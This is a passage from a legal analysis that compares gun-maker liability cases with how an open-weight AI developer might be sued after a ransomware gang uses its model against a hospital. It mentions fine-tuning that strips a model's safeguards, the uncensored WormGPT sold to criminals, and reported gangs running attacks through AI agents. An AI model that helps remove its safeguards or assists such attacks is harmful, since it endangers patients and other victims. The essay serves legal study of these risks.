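On 1 July 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in an office tower at 101 California Street, then killed himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 pistols made by Navegar. According to the California Supreme Court's *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001), Navegar advertised the pistol in magazines such as *Guns & Ammo* and *Soldier of Fortune* as "ideal for self-defense or recreation". One brochure said the finish had "excellent resistance to finger prints", and another told retailers that Navegar made "Weapons that are as tough as your toughest customer." The manual illustrated firing from the hip.

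The victims claimed that Navegar had broken California's restrictions on advertising assault weapons and so helped persuade Ferri to buy the pistols. They had little evidence that the advertising influenced him. Ferri did not ask for the TEC-DC9 by name in the Las Vegas shop where he bought the first one. A salesperson at another shop, where he had bought and returned a used TEC-9, remembered him wanting something compact that held a lot of rounds. Police found a Navegar catalogue in his apartment, but it was folded like the ones the company packed with its guns, so he probably got it after choosing the pistol. They also found many gun magazines, and the few they kept contained no Navegar advertisements. The trial judge called the supposed links between the advertising and the killings "little more than guesswork", and the victims did not appeal that part of the ruling.

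The victims appealed on ordinary negligence instead, arguing that Navegar should never have sold such a gun to the general public. This theory did not require Ferri to have seen an advertisement, because the advertisements served only as evidence that Navegar knew who its customers were. An intermediate court revived the claim, partly because of evidence that Navegar's marketing had increased the danger. The California Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. It held that the claim amounted to an argument that the pistol's risks outweighed its benefits, which the state's 1983 immunity statute barred.

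California repealed the statute the following year, which removed the decision's main legal basis, but the problem with the evidence would be the same today. Even if Ferri had read every advertisement, Navegar could have argued that he wanted a cheap pistol with a large magazine and would have bought one anyway.

### The Sandy Hook families

On 14 December 2012 Adam Lanza shot his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and killed 26 people. The attack took less than four and a half minutes, according to the opinion in *Soto v. Bushmaster*, which SCOTUSblog reproduces. The estates of nine victims sued the companies that made, distributed and sold his Bushmaster rifle.

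The plaintiffs in the Sandy Hook lawsuit argued that the AR-15 was a military weapon that no company should sell to civilians, and that Bushmaster had advertised it for military-style attacks. PropertyCasualty360's *73M settlement in Sandy Hook lawsuit could expand scope of CUTPA* (2022) quotes one advertisement: "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered."

In a 4 to 3 decision, Connecticut's highest court rejected most of the claims, including negligent entrustment, but let the advertising claim continue (Day Pitney, *Soto v. Bushmaster*, 2019). The families based that claim on the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which the court accepted under PLCAA's predicate exception. The surviving claim was that the companies marketed the rifle to civilians for criminal purposes and that this marketing contributed to the massacre, according to Justia's *Soto v. Bushmaster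 Firearms International, LLC*.

The choice of statute also gave the families the right to sue. Connecticut modelled its act on the Federal Trade Commission Act. Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Supreme Court Ruling in Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International* (2019) notes that only a government agency can enforce the federal act, but private plaintiffs can sue under Connecticut's. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office told the court that the legislature wanted private litigants to help enforce the act and had provided for their legal fees to encourage them.

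The ruling only allowed the families to try to prove their case. Lanza's mother had bought the rifle, and he killed her before driving to the school, so neither could say what had drawn them to it. The families alleged that the advertising had either inspired Lanza or led him to choose a deadlier weapon than he would otherwise have used. The court said proving this might be a "Herculean task".

The Sandy Hook families never had to prove at trial that the advertising influenced Lanza. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the gun companies' appeal in 2019, and Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, went bankrupt. In February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay $73 million. They may have feared a sympathetic jury more than the evidence about Lanza, so the settlement is weak support for the idea that advertising causes shootings.

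### The Edmund Burke School shooting

The most recent appeals decision on gun marketing is *Karen Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC* (2026), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas. The case arose from a shooting on 22 April 2022, when a 23-year-old man fired about 239 times from an apartment overlooking the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C., then killed himself. Karen Lowy, who was waiting in her car for her daughter, and Antonio Harris, a security guard, survived with severe injuries.

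Lowy and Harris sued more than a dozen companies that had made the shooter's rifles, accessories and ammunition. They alleged that the companies broke Virginia's false advertising and consumer protection laws by advertising military-style violence to impulsive young men, knowing that such men commit mass shootings. They also alleged that the companies were negligent and that some had violated federal and state machine-gun laws.

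In July 2024 a trial judge dismissed all the claims. He held that the victims lacked standing because they had not alleged that the advertising had a "determinative or coercive effect" on the gunman's decision to shoot. He added that PLCAA barred the claims anyway.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling on standing by 2 to 1 on 11 February 2026. Judge Robert King wrote that an injury can be traceable to a company if its conduct had a "predictable effect" on the person who did the harm. The victims alleged that the gunman called himself "an AR-15 aficionado", bought guns and accessories online, and carried out an attack that resembled the companies' advertisements. The court had to accept these allegations at this stage, and the majority thought they satisfied even the trial judge's stricter test. It did not require the victims to allege that he had seen each advertisement, because the companies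 and the police held most of the information about that.

Both sides asked the appeals court to decide whether PLCAA barred the suit, but the majority refused. It held that a judge who finds he has no power to hear a case cannot go on to decide it. The majority therefore vacated the PLCAA ruling without deciding whether it was right, and sent the case back.

Judge Marvin Quattlebaum dissented, noting that the complaint included 35 pages of the companies' online advertisements but did not allege that the gunman had seen any of them. It alleged that the advertising influenced him "while researching and planning" the shooting, by which time he had apparently already decided to commit it. Quattlebaum compared the case to that of a driver who accelerates a car into a crowd, and said nobody would hold the manufacturer liable for advertising the car's speed. He would also have dismissed the claims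 for lack of proximate cause. He took no position on whether PLCAA applied, but pointed out that the exceptions the victims might use also require proximate cause.

The majority held only that the victims have standing to sue in federal court, and it said that standing requires less than a tort claim does. The victims still have to overcome PLCAA and then prove that the advertising contributed to what the gunman did.

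The companies asked the US Supreme Court to intervene, with support from West Virginia, 21 other states and the National Rifle Association (U.S. Supreme Court, *Daniel Defense, LLC v. Karen Lowy* docket, 2026). *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Court had declined to halt the lawsuits. That leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing it, and the companies can raise PLCAA again in the trial court.

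### Uvalde and Buffalo

The gunman in Washington also owned a Daniel Defense DDM4 V7 rifle. About a month later, an 18-year-old used the same model to kill 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Families of the victims sued Daniel Defense, and in 2024 they also sued Meta and Activision. They allege that Daniel Defense promoted its rifles to teenagers through Meta's Instagram and that Activision's *Call of Duty* introduced the Uvalde gunman to the rifle he later chose.

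These families have better evidence of influence than the plaintiffs in *Merrill* had. They allege that the gunman bought the rifle from Daniel Defense's own website within half an hour of turning 18, so the company should have some record of its dealings with him. His age also matters, because a company is less convincing when it says it was advertising to people who could lawfully buy its product if it was cultivating customers who were still too young.

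The Buffalo cases arose from the murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in May 2022. Some of the families sued social media companies, alleging that the companies had designed their services to be addictive and had fed the gunman racist material that radicalised him. In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a New York appeals court voted 3 to 2 to dismiss those claims. The majority relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, and on the First Amendment's protection of speech. The dissenters thought the families were objecting to the design of the companies' products, which Section 230 does not protect.

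That ruling is little help to a company that writes its own advertisements, because Section 230 covers content from someone else. In the hospital example, if the family complained about a description the developer had written and uploaded, the website hosting the model could invoke Section 230 but the developer could not.

Another Buffalo case is a closer parallel to releasing open weights. New York limits magazines to ten rounds, and the gunman's rifle came with a lock, made by a company called Mean, that was supposed to keep a small magazine fixed in place. The gunman removed the lock. New York's attorney general sued Mean in May 2023, alleging that it advertised the lock as making rifles legal in the state while printing removal instructions on the packaging. Mean later settled. A developer would invite the same complaint if it assured the public that its safeguards would hold while publishing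 a guide to fine-tuning that clearly removed them.

### Four things to prove

A plaintiff who blames a crime on marketing has to prove each of the following, and the company has an answer to each:

1. The message was unlawful, because it was misleading or encouraged illegal conduct. The company will say that it was true, or that it was a boast nobody would take literally. Few buyers of a Bushmaster expected anyone to bow down.
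2. The company directed the message at people who were likely to act on it. The company will say that the same advertisement reached a great many hunters and collectors who never hurt anyone.
3. The message influenced this offender. The company will say that he never saw it, or had already made up his mind.
4. The influence led to the injury. The company will say that he would have committed the same crime with another product.

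The second point is the easiest for plaintiffs to support with evidence, because the advertisements are public and a company's internal documents may describe the customers it wanted. The third has caused the most trouble, because mass shooters often die in the attack and the police hold their phones and computers. Lowy sued the FBI under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the Washington gunman's weapons and supplies, and the government resisted. Quattlebaum suggested that the victims could also have sued the gunman's estate or hired investigators.

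Judges disagree about how much the fourth point requires. Quattlebaum wanted facts explaining how the advertisements persuaded the gunman both to buy the products and to shoot people at a school. The Sandy Hook families proposed an easier theory to prove, that Lanza might have attacked the school anyway but killed fewer people with a less deadly gun. On that theory, a jury would have to believe that he cared which rifle he used and that advertising influenced his choice, as it is meant to, but not that an advertisement turned him into a murderer.

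### Protection for truthful advertising

The First Amendment limits what a state can punish a company for saying. The Supreme Court set out the usual test for commercial speech, which mostly means advertising, in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Commercial speech gets no protection if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict any other advertising, a state needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly serve that interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

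Gun companies try to show that their advertisements promote lawful uses. In *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a California ban on marketing guns in ways that reasonably appear attractive to minors was probably unconstitutional. The court reasoned that minors in California may lawfully hunt and shoot at targets under supervision, and that the state had not shown the ban would reduce gun violence. The court in *Soto* thought the First Amendment would not protect Bushmaster if the families proved their allegations, because its advertisements would then have promoted crimes. The case settled before anyone decided whether a slogan like Bushmaster's did so.

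A company can also be liable for statements that do not look like advertisements. In the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a plaintiff alleged that Nike had made false statements about working conditions in the factories making its shoes, in press releases and letters responding to criticism. Nike said that it was taking part in a public debate. The court held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was addressing its customers, among others, and describing its own business to protect its sales. It also observed that Nike could readily check its own factual claims. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and the parties settled.

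This reasoning would cover much of what a developer says about safety when it releases a model. The developer knows whether it ran the tests it describes and what the results were. It would have a better defence for a prediction, such as a statement that it believes the benefits of release outweigh the risks, if it really believed this.

### What developers say about open models

Developers' statements about their open models vary widely. Mistral told users that an early model it published in 2023 had no moderation mechanisms. The programmer Eric Hartford describes his Dolphin models, which he adapts from other developers' open weights, as uncensored. He also warns that they will comply with unethical requests and advises anyone offering them to the public to add their own safeguards. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it said the results of its worst-case fine-tuning tests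 fell below its own threshold for high risk.

In 2023 someone openly advertised a service called WormGPT on a hacking forum as a tool for illegal work. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. The advertisement is the clearest match for the conduct alleged in *Soto*, but the seller wrote it, not EleutherAI. A victim of WormGPT would therefore have a strong marketing claim against the seller, who was hard to find, but none against EleutherAI.

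Suppose that the developer in the hospital example had made one of the following statements before the attack:

| The developer's statement | Would the statement be unlawful? | Could the family connect it to the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good for breaking into other people's networks | Probably, because it promotes a crime | Yes, if the gang saw it |
| The model is "uncensored" | Probably not, if that is true | Perhaps, if the gang was looking for such a model |
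| The developer tested the model's hacking ability and found it weak, when it had run no tests | Yes, if customers would care | With difficulty, because it did not mislead the gang |
| An accurate model card, with benchmark scores | No | Perhaps, if the gang chose by score |

The second and third statements are the ones a real company is most likely to make, and the family would have trouble with either.

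People have lawful reasons to want an uncensored model. Novelists write about murder, and a hospital's security staff may need help testing their defences. The developer could therefore argue that it truthfully described a lawful product. The family would need something more, such as advertisements on criminal forums or examples of ransomware in the promotional material. In the hospital example, the model also became uncensored only when the gang removed its safeguards. If a third person had removed them and promoted the result as uncensored, the family's marketing claim would be against that person.

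A false statement about testing is easier to challenge, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But neither the gang nor the patient would have relied on it, so the family would have to find somebody else who did. The hospital's security staff might have put off repairing a flaw because they read that the model could not find flaws of that kind. Or the website hosting the model might have a rule against untested models and have accepted this one because of the statement. Either argument could succeed with good evidence, such as an email from the hospital's staff citing the developer's report, but most families would not have any.

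The accurate model card is similar to Navegar's statement about fingerprints, in that a criminal might find the information useful while a lawful customer merely finds it convenient. A gang can use a high score on a hacking benchmark to choose which model to download, but hospitals can use the same score to learn what they need to defend against, and researchers and governments can use it to judge the release. Courts have good reason not to impose liability for such statements, even when a criminal has read them. If a developer publishes its results as research rather than to promote a product, the First Amendment probably protects them more strongly than it protects advertising.

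The false statement about testing would be more useful to state officials than to the family, because an attorney general can usually seek penalties or a court order without proving that it caused a particular injury. In 2024 the Texas attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, an AI company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the software made things up. The company stood by its figures but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

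Because PLCAA does not protect AI developers, the family would not have to show that the developer knowingly broke the law unless the state's own statute required it. But consumer protection statutes have their own limits. Connecticut allowed the Sandy Hook families to seek damages for deaths, while California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property, and recover only what the defendant took from them. Most of these statutes also cover only trade or commerce, so they, like products liability law, might not apply to a noncommercial release.

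Liability for statements also gives developers a reason to say little. A developer that never tests its model and publishes the weights without comment has made no false claim, while a careful company that publishes a long safety report might get something wrong in it. California addressed part of this problem in 2025 with a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the death of one patient would not qualify.

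## Knowingly helping a crime

A developer that promoted its model to criminals might be liable for more than its advertising. Under the doctrine of aiding and abetting, a person who deliberately helps someone commit a crime shares responsibility for it. The helper can be prosecuted and, in many situations, sued for damages. A gun company that aids and abets an illegal sale has broken a law on gun sales, so a suit against it may be allowed under PLCAA's predicate exception. Mexico's government tried this argument, and in 2025 its case led to the Supreme Court's first substantial ruling on PLCAA.

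### Mexico's allegations

Mexico has two legal gun shops, both in military-run compounds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Customers must supply a drug test and a psychological evaluation, among other things. Even so, gun homicides rose from fewer than 2,500 in 2003 to about 23,000 in 2019. Mexico blamed guns smuggled from the United States, which it said made up 70% to 90% of those recovered at its crime scenes. ATF's figure for 2019 to 2024 is 67.3% of the guns it traced.

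Mexico's basic complaint was that the gun makers had not taken reasonable care to prevent trafficking. PLCAA bars that claim, so Mexico also accused them of aiding and abetting dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It made three kinds of allegation:

1. The makers kept supplying dealers who they knew were selling to traffickers.
2. The makers did not control how dealers sold their guns. They could have forbidden bulk sales to one customer, for example, or sales from dealers' homes.
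3. The makers designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels. Mexico pointed to military-style rifles, serial numbers that criminals could easily remove, and Colt pistols with names such as "El Jefe" and "Emiliano Zapata 1911".

A trial judge dismissed Mexico's suit in 2022, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, revived it in January 2024 in *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc.* The judges imagined a manufacturer at the border handing ten guns to a distributor, who hands them to a dealer, who hands them to ten customers. Eight of the customers are well-known buyers for a cartel. When the dealer orders ten more guns, the manufacturer adjusts its advertising to appeal to the cartel and sends the guns. The judges thought this was clearly aiding and abetting, and that Mexico had alleged something similar. They also cited Mexico's estimate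 that the companies together received more than $170 million a year from trafficked guns.

The example's weakness is that the manufacturer can see who is buying. Real gun makers sell to distributors and may never learn which dealers supply the cartels. Mexico alleged that they did know, and the First Circuit accepted the allegation as true at this early stage of the case.

### Wanting the crime to succeed

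In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the First Circuit. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on a 1938 rule from Judge Learned Hand, under which a helper is liable only if he takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and acts to make it succeed.

Kagan drew several principles from earlier cases. Aiding and abetting usually concerns help with a specific crime. A company can be liable for helping with a whole category of crimes, but only if its participation is correspondingly "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the company had a separate duty to act. Ordinary business that sometimes helps a criminal also rarely counts, even when the merchant knows that some customers will misuse the goods.

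Mexico's allegations failed under these principles. It had not identified a particular illegal sale that a maker had assisted, or named the corrupt dealers. It cited a 2010 newspaper article listing the twelve dealers whose guns turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, but the article said that sales volume or location might explain the list. Mexico also criticized the makers for treating corrupt dealers the same as honest ones, but Kagan took this as evidence that the makers had not gone out of their way to help anyone commit a crime.

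The gun makers' failure to police independent shops was an omission, so the allegation about weak controls added little. The allegations about gun design also added little, because many law-abiding Americans buy AR-15 rifles, many law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like a pistol with a Spanish name, and federal law did not require serial numbers that could not be removed.

The justices had little doubt that some dealers sold illegally to traffickers and that the makers knew it. They also accepted that the makers could do more to find those dealers and cut them off. In their view, this showed indifference, which is not enough for aiding and abetting. A company can therefore profit from sales it knows will partly supply criminals without being their accomplice.

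In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that a plaintiff using the predicate exception might first need a court to find the company guilty or liable for the underlying violation. If other justices adopted that view, few shooting victims could use the exception, because prosecutors seldom charge gun makers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's case failed mainly because it had not identified specific violations of gun laws. She left open whether the same business practices might amount to aiding and abetting under other statutes or under judge-made law.

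### A drug wholesaler and three technology companies

Kagan contrasted two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug wholesaler was convicted of conspiring with John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. In late 1939 the company was sending Tate, who sold the tablets illegally, 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day.

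The federal Bureau of Narcotics had also warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source of supply. About 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although there were more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering discounts on smaller lots, and once sent Tate a red sticker urging him to order ahead to get them. When the Bureau suggested ending the discounts, the company lowered its prices to match.

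The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Quantity discounts and high-pressure selling would have been innocent if the product had been sugar, but morphine had little lawful demand for them to stimulate. The justices compared the difference between sugar and morphine to the difference between hunting rifles and machine guns. They added in a footnote that a seller might lawfully keep supplying a customer it knew to be a criminal, as long as it did not encourage the purchases.

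The First Circuit had found this case "remarkably analogous" to Mexico's. Kagan distinguished the two because the wholesaler had worked to increase one known offender's purchases, whereas the gun makers had sold to everyone on the same terms.

She found a closer match in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a member of the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf in a Turkish nightclub, his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) explains that they relied on a federal statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives it substantial assistance. They said the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and its supporters had used services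 open to more than a billion people.

Open weights resemble those services more than they resemble Tate's morphine, because they are open to everyone and most of their uses are lawful.

### Internet providers and copyright

In the next major case, the defendant had received much more specific warnings. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, because some subscribers were illegally sharing songs. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for illegal sharing. In that time, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system of warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

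In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, but the justices gave different reasons. Seven of them held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the makers of some file-sharing software did by promoting it for that purpose, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The justices cited the Betamax video recorder as a product with a substantial lawful use, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

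*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test that required only knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She pointed out that the rule would protect a provider that sold an internet connection to a customer who said he needed one because another provider had cut him off for piracy.

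Sotomayor would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Her example was someone who gives a gun to a person, knowing for certain that the person will shoot somebody. A court could find that the giver intentionally aided the shooting, even if he did not want it to happen. Cox lacked this kind of knowledge because the notices identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

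*Cox* is a copyright case, so it would not control a suit over a hospital patient's death. State courts also define aiding and abetting under their own tort law, and some might hold a helper liable for knowingly giving substantial help, without proof that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. But a developer would certainly cite all these rulings, and a state judge would probably take them seriously.

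### Three versions of the hospital example

Under the federal cases, the developer has not aided and abetted the ransomware gang just because it knows some users will attack hospitals, even if it said so in the report it published with the model. The patient's family could point out that no independent distributor stood between the developer and the gang, as one did between the gun makers and the dealers. But the distributors mattered mainly because they made it less likely that the makers knew about particular dealers, and a developer that publishes weights may know nothing about the people who download them.

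The family would do no better by arguing that the safeguards were easy to remove. Mexico made a similar argument about serial numbers, and the justices treated it as a complaint that the manufacturers had failed to improve their product. Tests showing that the model could disable a hospital would prove that the developer understood the danger, but not that it wanted anyone to attack one. The answer might be different if a statute allowed only approved users to have such a model. A developer that knowingly supplied it to anyone else would then look more like the morphine wholesaler, whose product had few lawful buyers outside a regulated trade.

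Suppose the police warn the developer that a particular customer is preparing to attack hospitals. The developer cannot take back the weights, but it keeps selling the customer technical support. This is the hardest case. The developer knows who the criminal is and what he plans, and it is actively helping him rather than failing to prevent harm. Sotomayor's example of the gun favours the family, but Kagan doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough on its own, and the footnote in *Direct Sales* also gives sellers some leeway.

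Liability would probably depend on the kind of support the developer gave. If its engineers helped the customer adapt the model to break into hospital networks, they would be taking part in the attack, and a court could easily infer that they meant it to succeed. If the customer only received the same automatic updates as everyone else, the developer would probably not be liable. Ordinary paid support falls between these, and a court would look at how convincing the warning was and whether the help had any use apart from the attack.

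If the police warned the developer only after the patient had died, any support it gave after the warning could make it liable for the next attack but not for this one.

Finally, suppose that the developer trains a model for breaking into other people's networks and promotes it to criminals. The developer is now knowingly helping crime, because its advertising shows that it wants its customers' attacks to succeed and it is supplying the means. It could be liable without knowing which gang was attacking which hospital. Helping criminals would be its whole business, and a court could find that its help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The family would still have to show that the gang used the model and that the model helped the attack. But they might not have to prove that the gang had seen the advertisements, which they would have to prove if they blamed the attack on marketing, because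 here the advertisements would be evidence of the developer's intent.

A model trained for break-ins can be a lawful product, however. Companies pay specialists to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer that sold a model to those specialists could argue, as the makers of AR-15 rifles did, that its product was lawful, even if criminals also liked it. The family would need evidence that the developer was courting criminals. An advertisement on a hacking forum, like the one for WormGPT, would be good evidence, but a high score on a test of hacking skill would not.

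### Negligence without intent

A developer that only knows some users will attack hospitals has not aided and abetted them. It could still be liable for negligence, because that claim does not require the family to prove that the developer wanted an attack.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out that, because of PLCAA, the Supreme Court had no occasion to consider whether the gun makers Mexico sued had been negligent. Kagan wrote that responsible manufacturers "might well impose constraints" on their distributors and dealers to reduce illegal sales. This did not help Mexico prove aiding and abetting, but a plaintiff suing for negligence would try to use it to show what a careful company does. The justices also did not decide whether the makers had proximately caused Mexico's losses.

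A developer has no equivalent of PLCAA, so Mexico's defeat would not by itself get the family's negligence claim dismissed. The developer would do better to rely on *Hamilton*, where gun makers won on negligence. But that defence would be of little use to a developer that had deliberately helped the gang, because it would be answering for its own conduct.

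## Proving that a particular maker caused the harm

The patient's family has to show that this developer's model played a part in the death, whether they sue for negligence, a defective design or deliberate help. Gun victims can usually name the manufacturer, because its name is on the gun.

### From a recovered gun to its maker

ATF lists the markings investigators need to trace a gun: the manufacturer, the model if it has one, the calibre or gauge, a serial number on the frame or receiver (the gun's main part), and the importer's name if the gun was made abroad. Anyone who has the gun can read the maker's name on it.

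Finding out how the gun got from the factory to the crime takes more work. Police send the gun's markings to ATF's National Tracing Center. Its staff ask the manufacturer or importer who bought the gun, then follow the sales to the last buyer that a licensed dealer recorded. According to ATF (2026), the centre handles over 600,000 requests a year, and about 75% produce a lead that police can use. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, ATF traced the gun he had left behind, and police arrested him within hours. Dealers must send their records to ATF if they close, and ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* shows that the centre used such records to complete 46% of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023.

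A trace ends with the last recorded sale, though, and the gun may have changed hands many times since. Among guns that ATF traced to a buyer in those two years, police found 13% with that buyer and 56% with somebody else, and did not know who had held the rest. For guns traced in 2023, the median time from sale to recovery was 2.9 years. Home-made ghost guns often cannot be traced. Police sent ATF 92,702 of them between 2017 and 2023, which Everytown (2026) puts at about 4% of traced crime guns.

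### Limits on trace data

Trace records could help a plaintiff show that a manufacturer kept supplying a dealer whose guns often turned up at crime scenes. Since 2003, Congress has kept most of those records out of civil courts through conditions on ATF's funding, known as the Tiahrt amendments. ATF may not gather dealers' records into a central file, or spend money on disclosing its trace database to anyone except law enforcement agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), Congress worded these limits to last until it repeals them. Even if a plaintiff obtains trace data in some other way, the amendments forbid using it as evidence in a civil case, according to Giffords, a gun-control organisation.

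According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2009), a coalition of 210 mayors wanted Congress to repeal the restrictions, while ATF and the largest police union wanted to keep them. Gun Owners of America argues in *ATF's Repeated Violations of the Tiahrt Amendments Cannot Go Unpunished* that plaintiffs would use high trace counts to harass busy city gun shops. The NSSF, the industry's trade association, also stresses that a trace does not show that the dealer did anything wrong. Both groups are right that a count means little without the dealer's sales figures, but a court could compare the two if it had the data.

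Judges disagree about how far the limits reach. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that a news organisation could obtain some aggregate figures, while a federal judge in Washington, D.C., denied Baltimore's request for trace data in January 2026. Everytown Law's *Obtaining Data from ATF and Defendants in Discovery* advises plaintiffs to ask the gun companies for their own records instead. In 2025 a federal judge ordered Arizona gun dealers, whom Mexico had sued separately from the manufacturers, to hand over their sales forms. But a plaintiff can usually demand such records only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and PLCAA ends many cases before then.

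Police files can also be unavailable to victims. In 2018, a man shot and killed Amber Clark outside the Sacramento library where she worked. Her family asked the authorities how he had obtained the gun, and a court allowed the authorities to withhold that information while the criminal case continued. Everytown, Brady, Giffords Law Center and Global Action on Gun Violence described the case to the Fourth Circuit in their *Amici Curiae Brief in Support of Appellants*, which supported the victims in *Lowy*, and argued that victims often have to sue before they can see the evidence.

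### Which model the gang used

The family in the hospital example would first have to show that the gang used AI at all. A jury might readily believe this, judging by headlines like CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Showing which model the gang used is much harder, particularly when investigators can examine only the victim's computers.

*3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, describes an attack in September 2026 that began at a British school. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, and took no longer to rewrite the command completely than to change one detail. Baciu inferred that a language model was handling the retries. But Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model was used, whether it ran locally, or whether a person was copying its answers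 across by hand. IBM had a similar problem with Slopoly, a malicious script whose thorough comments and unused function suggested that an AI model had helped write it. A plaintiff with only this kind of evidence might be unable to prove whose model was used, just as a shooting victim who has the bullet but not the gun might be unable to prove who made the gun.

Attackers sometimes leave better evidence. The security firm CloudSEK found a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang had left open to the internet. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that the server held notes for resuming work with an AI agent called OpenCode, the hacker's instructions, and a record of progress against each target. CloudSEK also studied a server used by an affiliate of another gang, Aurora. Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan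 Cyberattacks* reports that this server contained command histories and material from the coding assistant Cursor.

Such files might show a jury exactly what the AI did. But OpenCode and Cursor can both work with models from several developers, so the name of the assistant does not identify the model. In another case, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) identifies the model's developer as DeepSeek. DeepSeek both publishes weights and runs its models as a service, so its name alone does not establish which of the two the hacker used.

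If the police seized the gang's computer and found the weights on it, they could identify the model about as reliably as they can identify a gun. An examiner can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the hash of the published file. Fine-tuning would change the hash, but the altered weights would usually remain close enough to the originals for an expert to trace them. Getting the computer would be harder than getting a gun, because a gunman often drops the gun or still has it when the police arrive, while a ransomware gang may never have been in the same country as the hospital.

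Other companies might have useful records. The website that hosts the weights may log downloads, and a cloud company may know who rented the hardware that ran the model. Companies that run open models for paying customers may keep those customers' requests. But a popular model can have a huge number of downloads, many of them anonymous, and the gang could have got its copy from someone else.

If the family did identify the model, they would have an easier task than many gun victims. Each shooting has its own chain of sales, whereas a developer of open weights decides once to publish them for everyone. The developer's test results and internal emails about that decision would be relevant to every later attack with the model, so evidence that one victim's lawyers uncovered could help the next victim.

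### How publishing weights affects the evidence

If the ransomware gang had used a model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs might show the gang's account, its requests and the model's responses. A developer that publishes the weights has no such logs. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing weights, though the riskier way to release a model, can therefore be safer for the developer in court, because victims will find it harder to prove that a criminal used that particular model.

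Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, but the developer here would have destroyed nothing.

Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is a problem under negligence and a worse one under strict liability. In a negligence case, a jury can hold the choice of a riskier release against the developer if it had no good reason for it. Under strict liability the developer's reasons don't matter, so nothing offsets the advantage of leaving no records. This is a fair argument for negligence, but a jury will consider the developer's reasons only if the family can identify the model, so a developer that expected nobody to identify it would have little to fear under either rule.

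### Whether the model made a difference

Even if the police find the model on the gang's computer, the family has to show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had been careful.

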